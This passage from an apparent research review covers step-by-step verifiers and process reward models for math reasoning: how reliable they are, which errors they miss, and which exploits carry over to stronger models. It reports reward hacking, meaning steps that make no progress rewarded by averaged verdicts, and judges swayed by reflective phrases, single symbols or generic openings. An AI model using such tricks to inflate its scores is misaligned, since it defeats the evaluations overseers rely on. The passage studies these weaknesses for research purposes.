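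Agreement between models is a poor substitute for expert checking. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), open models certified solutions step by step or declined to answer. Of the certified solutions, 87.6% matched the answer key, but outside models accepted the reasoning in only 61.0–67.6%. Pairs of open models that audited the reasoning agreed barely more than expected by chance, so we can't tell from these figures how many certified solutions were unsound.

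### Which weaknesses carry over

Written reasoning helps most with errors that a calculation or comparison can expose, such as the false discount rule. It helps less with omissions, because the verifier has to identify something the argument needs but lacks. It also doesn't reliably keep the verifier focused on the original question, as the appended problems show.

A verifier that reasons better will still accept a true restatement, because it is a valid step. A reward that adds up or averages verdicts will therefore still encourage steps that make no progress.

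There is much less evidence about style. Reflective phrases have swayed judges that choose between two answers, but the studies of ThinkPRM, ScalePRM and TIPS did not test whether adding "clearly" or "let me double-check" to a step changes its score, nor did they isolate the effect of layout. *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* (2026) recounts that judges that compare an answer with a reference have accepted single symbols and generic opening phrases, but it is unclear whether current judges still do.

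The error rates of small open PRMs from 2024 and 2025 should therefore not be applied to strong reasoning models, which catch far more errors on the same benchmarks. Phrases or strings that wrongly raised one small PRM's scores are even less likely to work on these models. The effects of labelling conventions and reward formulas should last longer, because they don't depend on how good the verifier is at mathematics. The older results remain relevant wherever developers still use number-only PRMs to save computing time. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution, which takes a lot of computation in a search that scores thousands of partial solutions.
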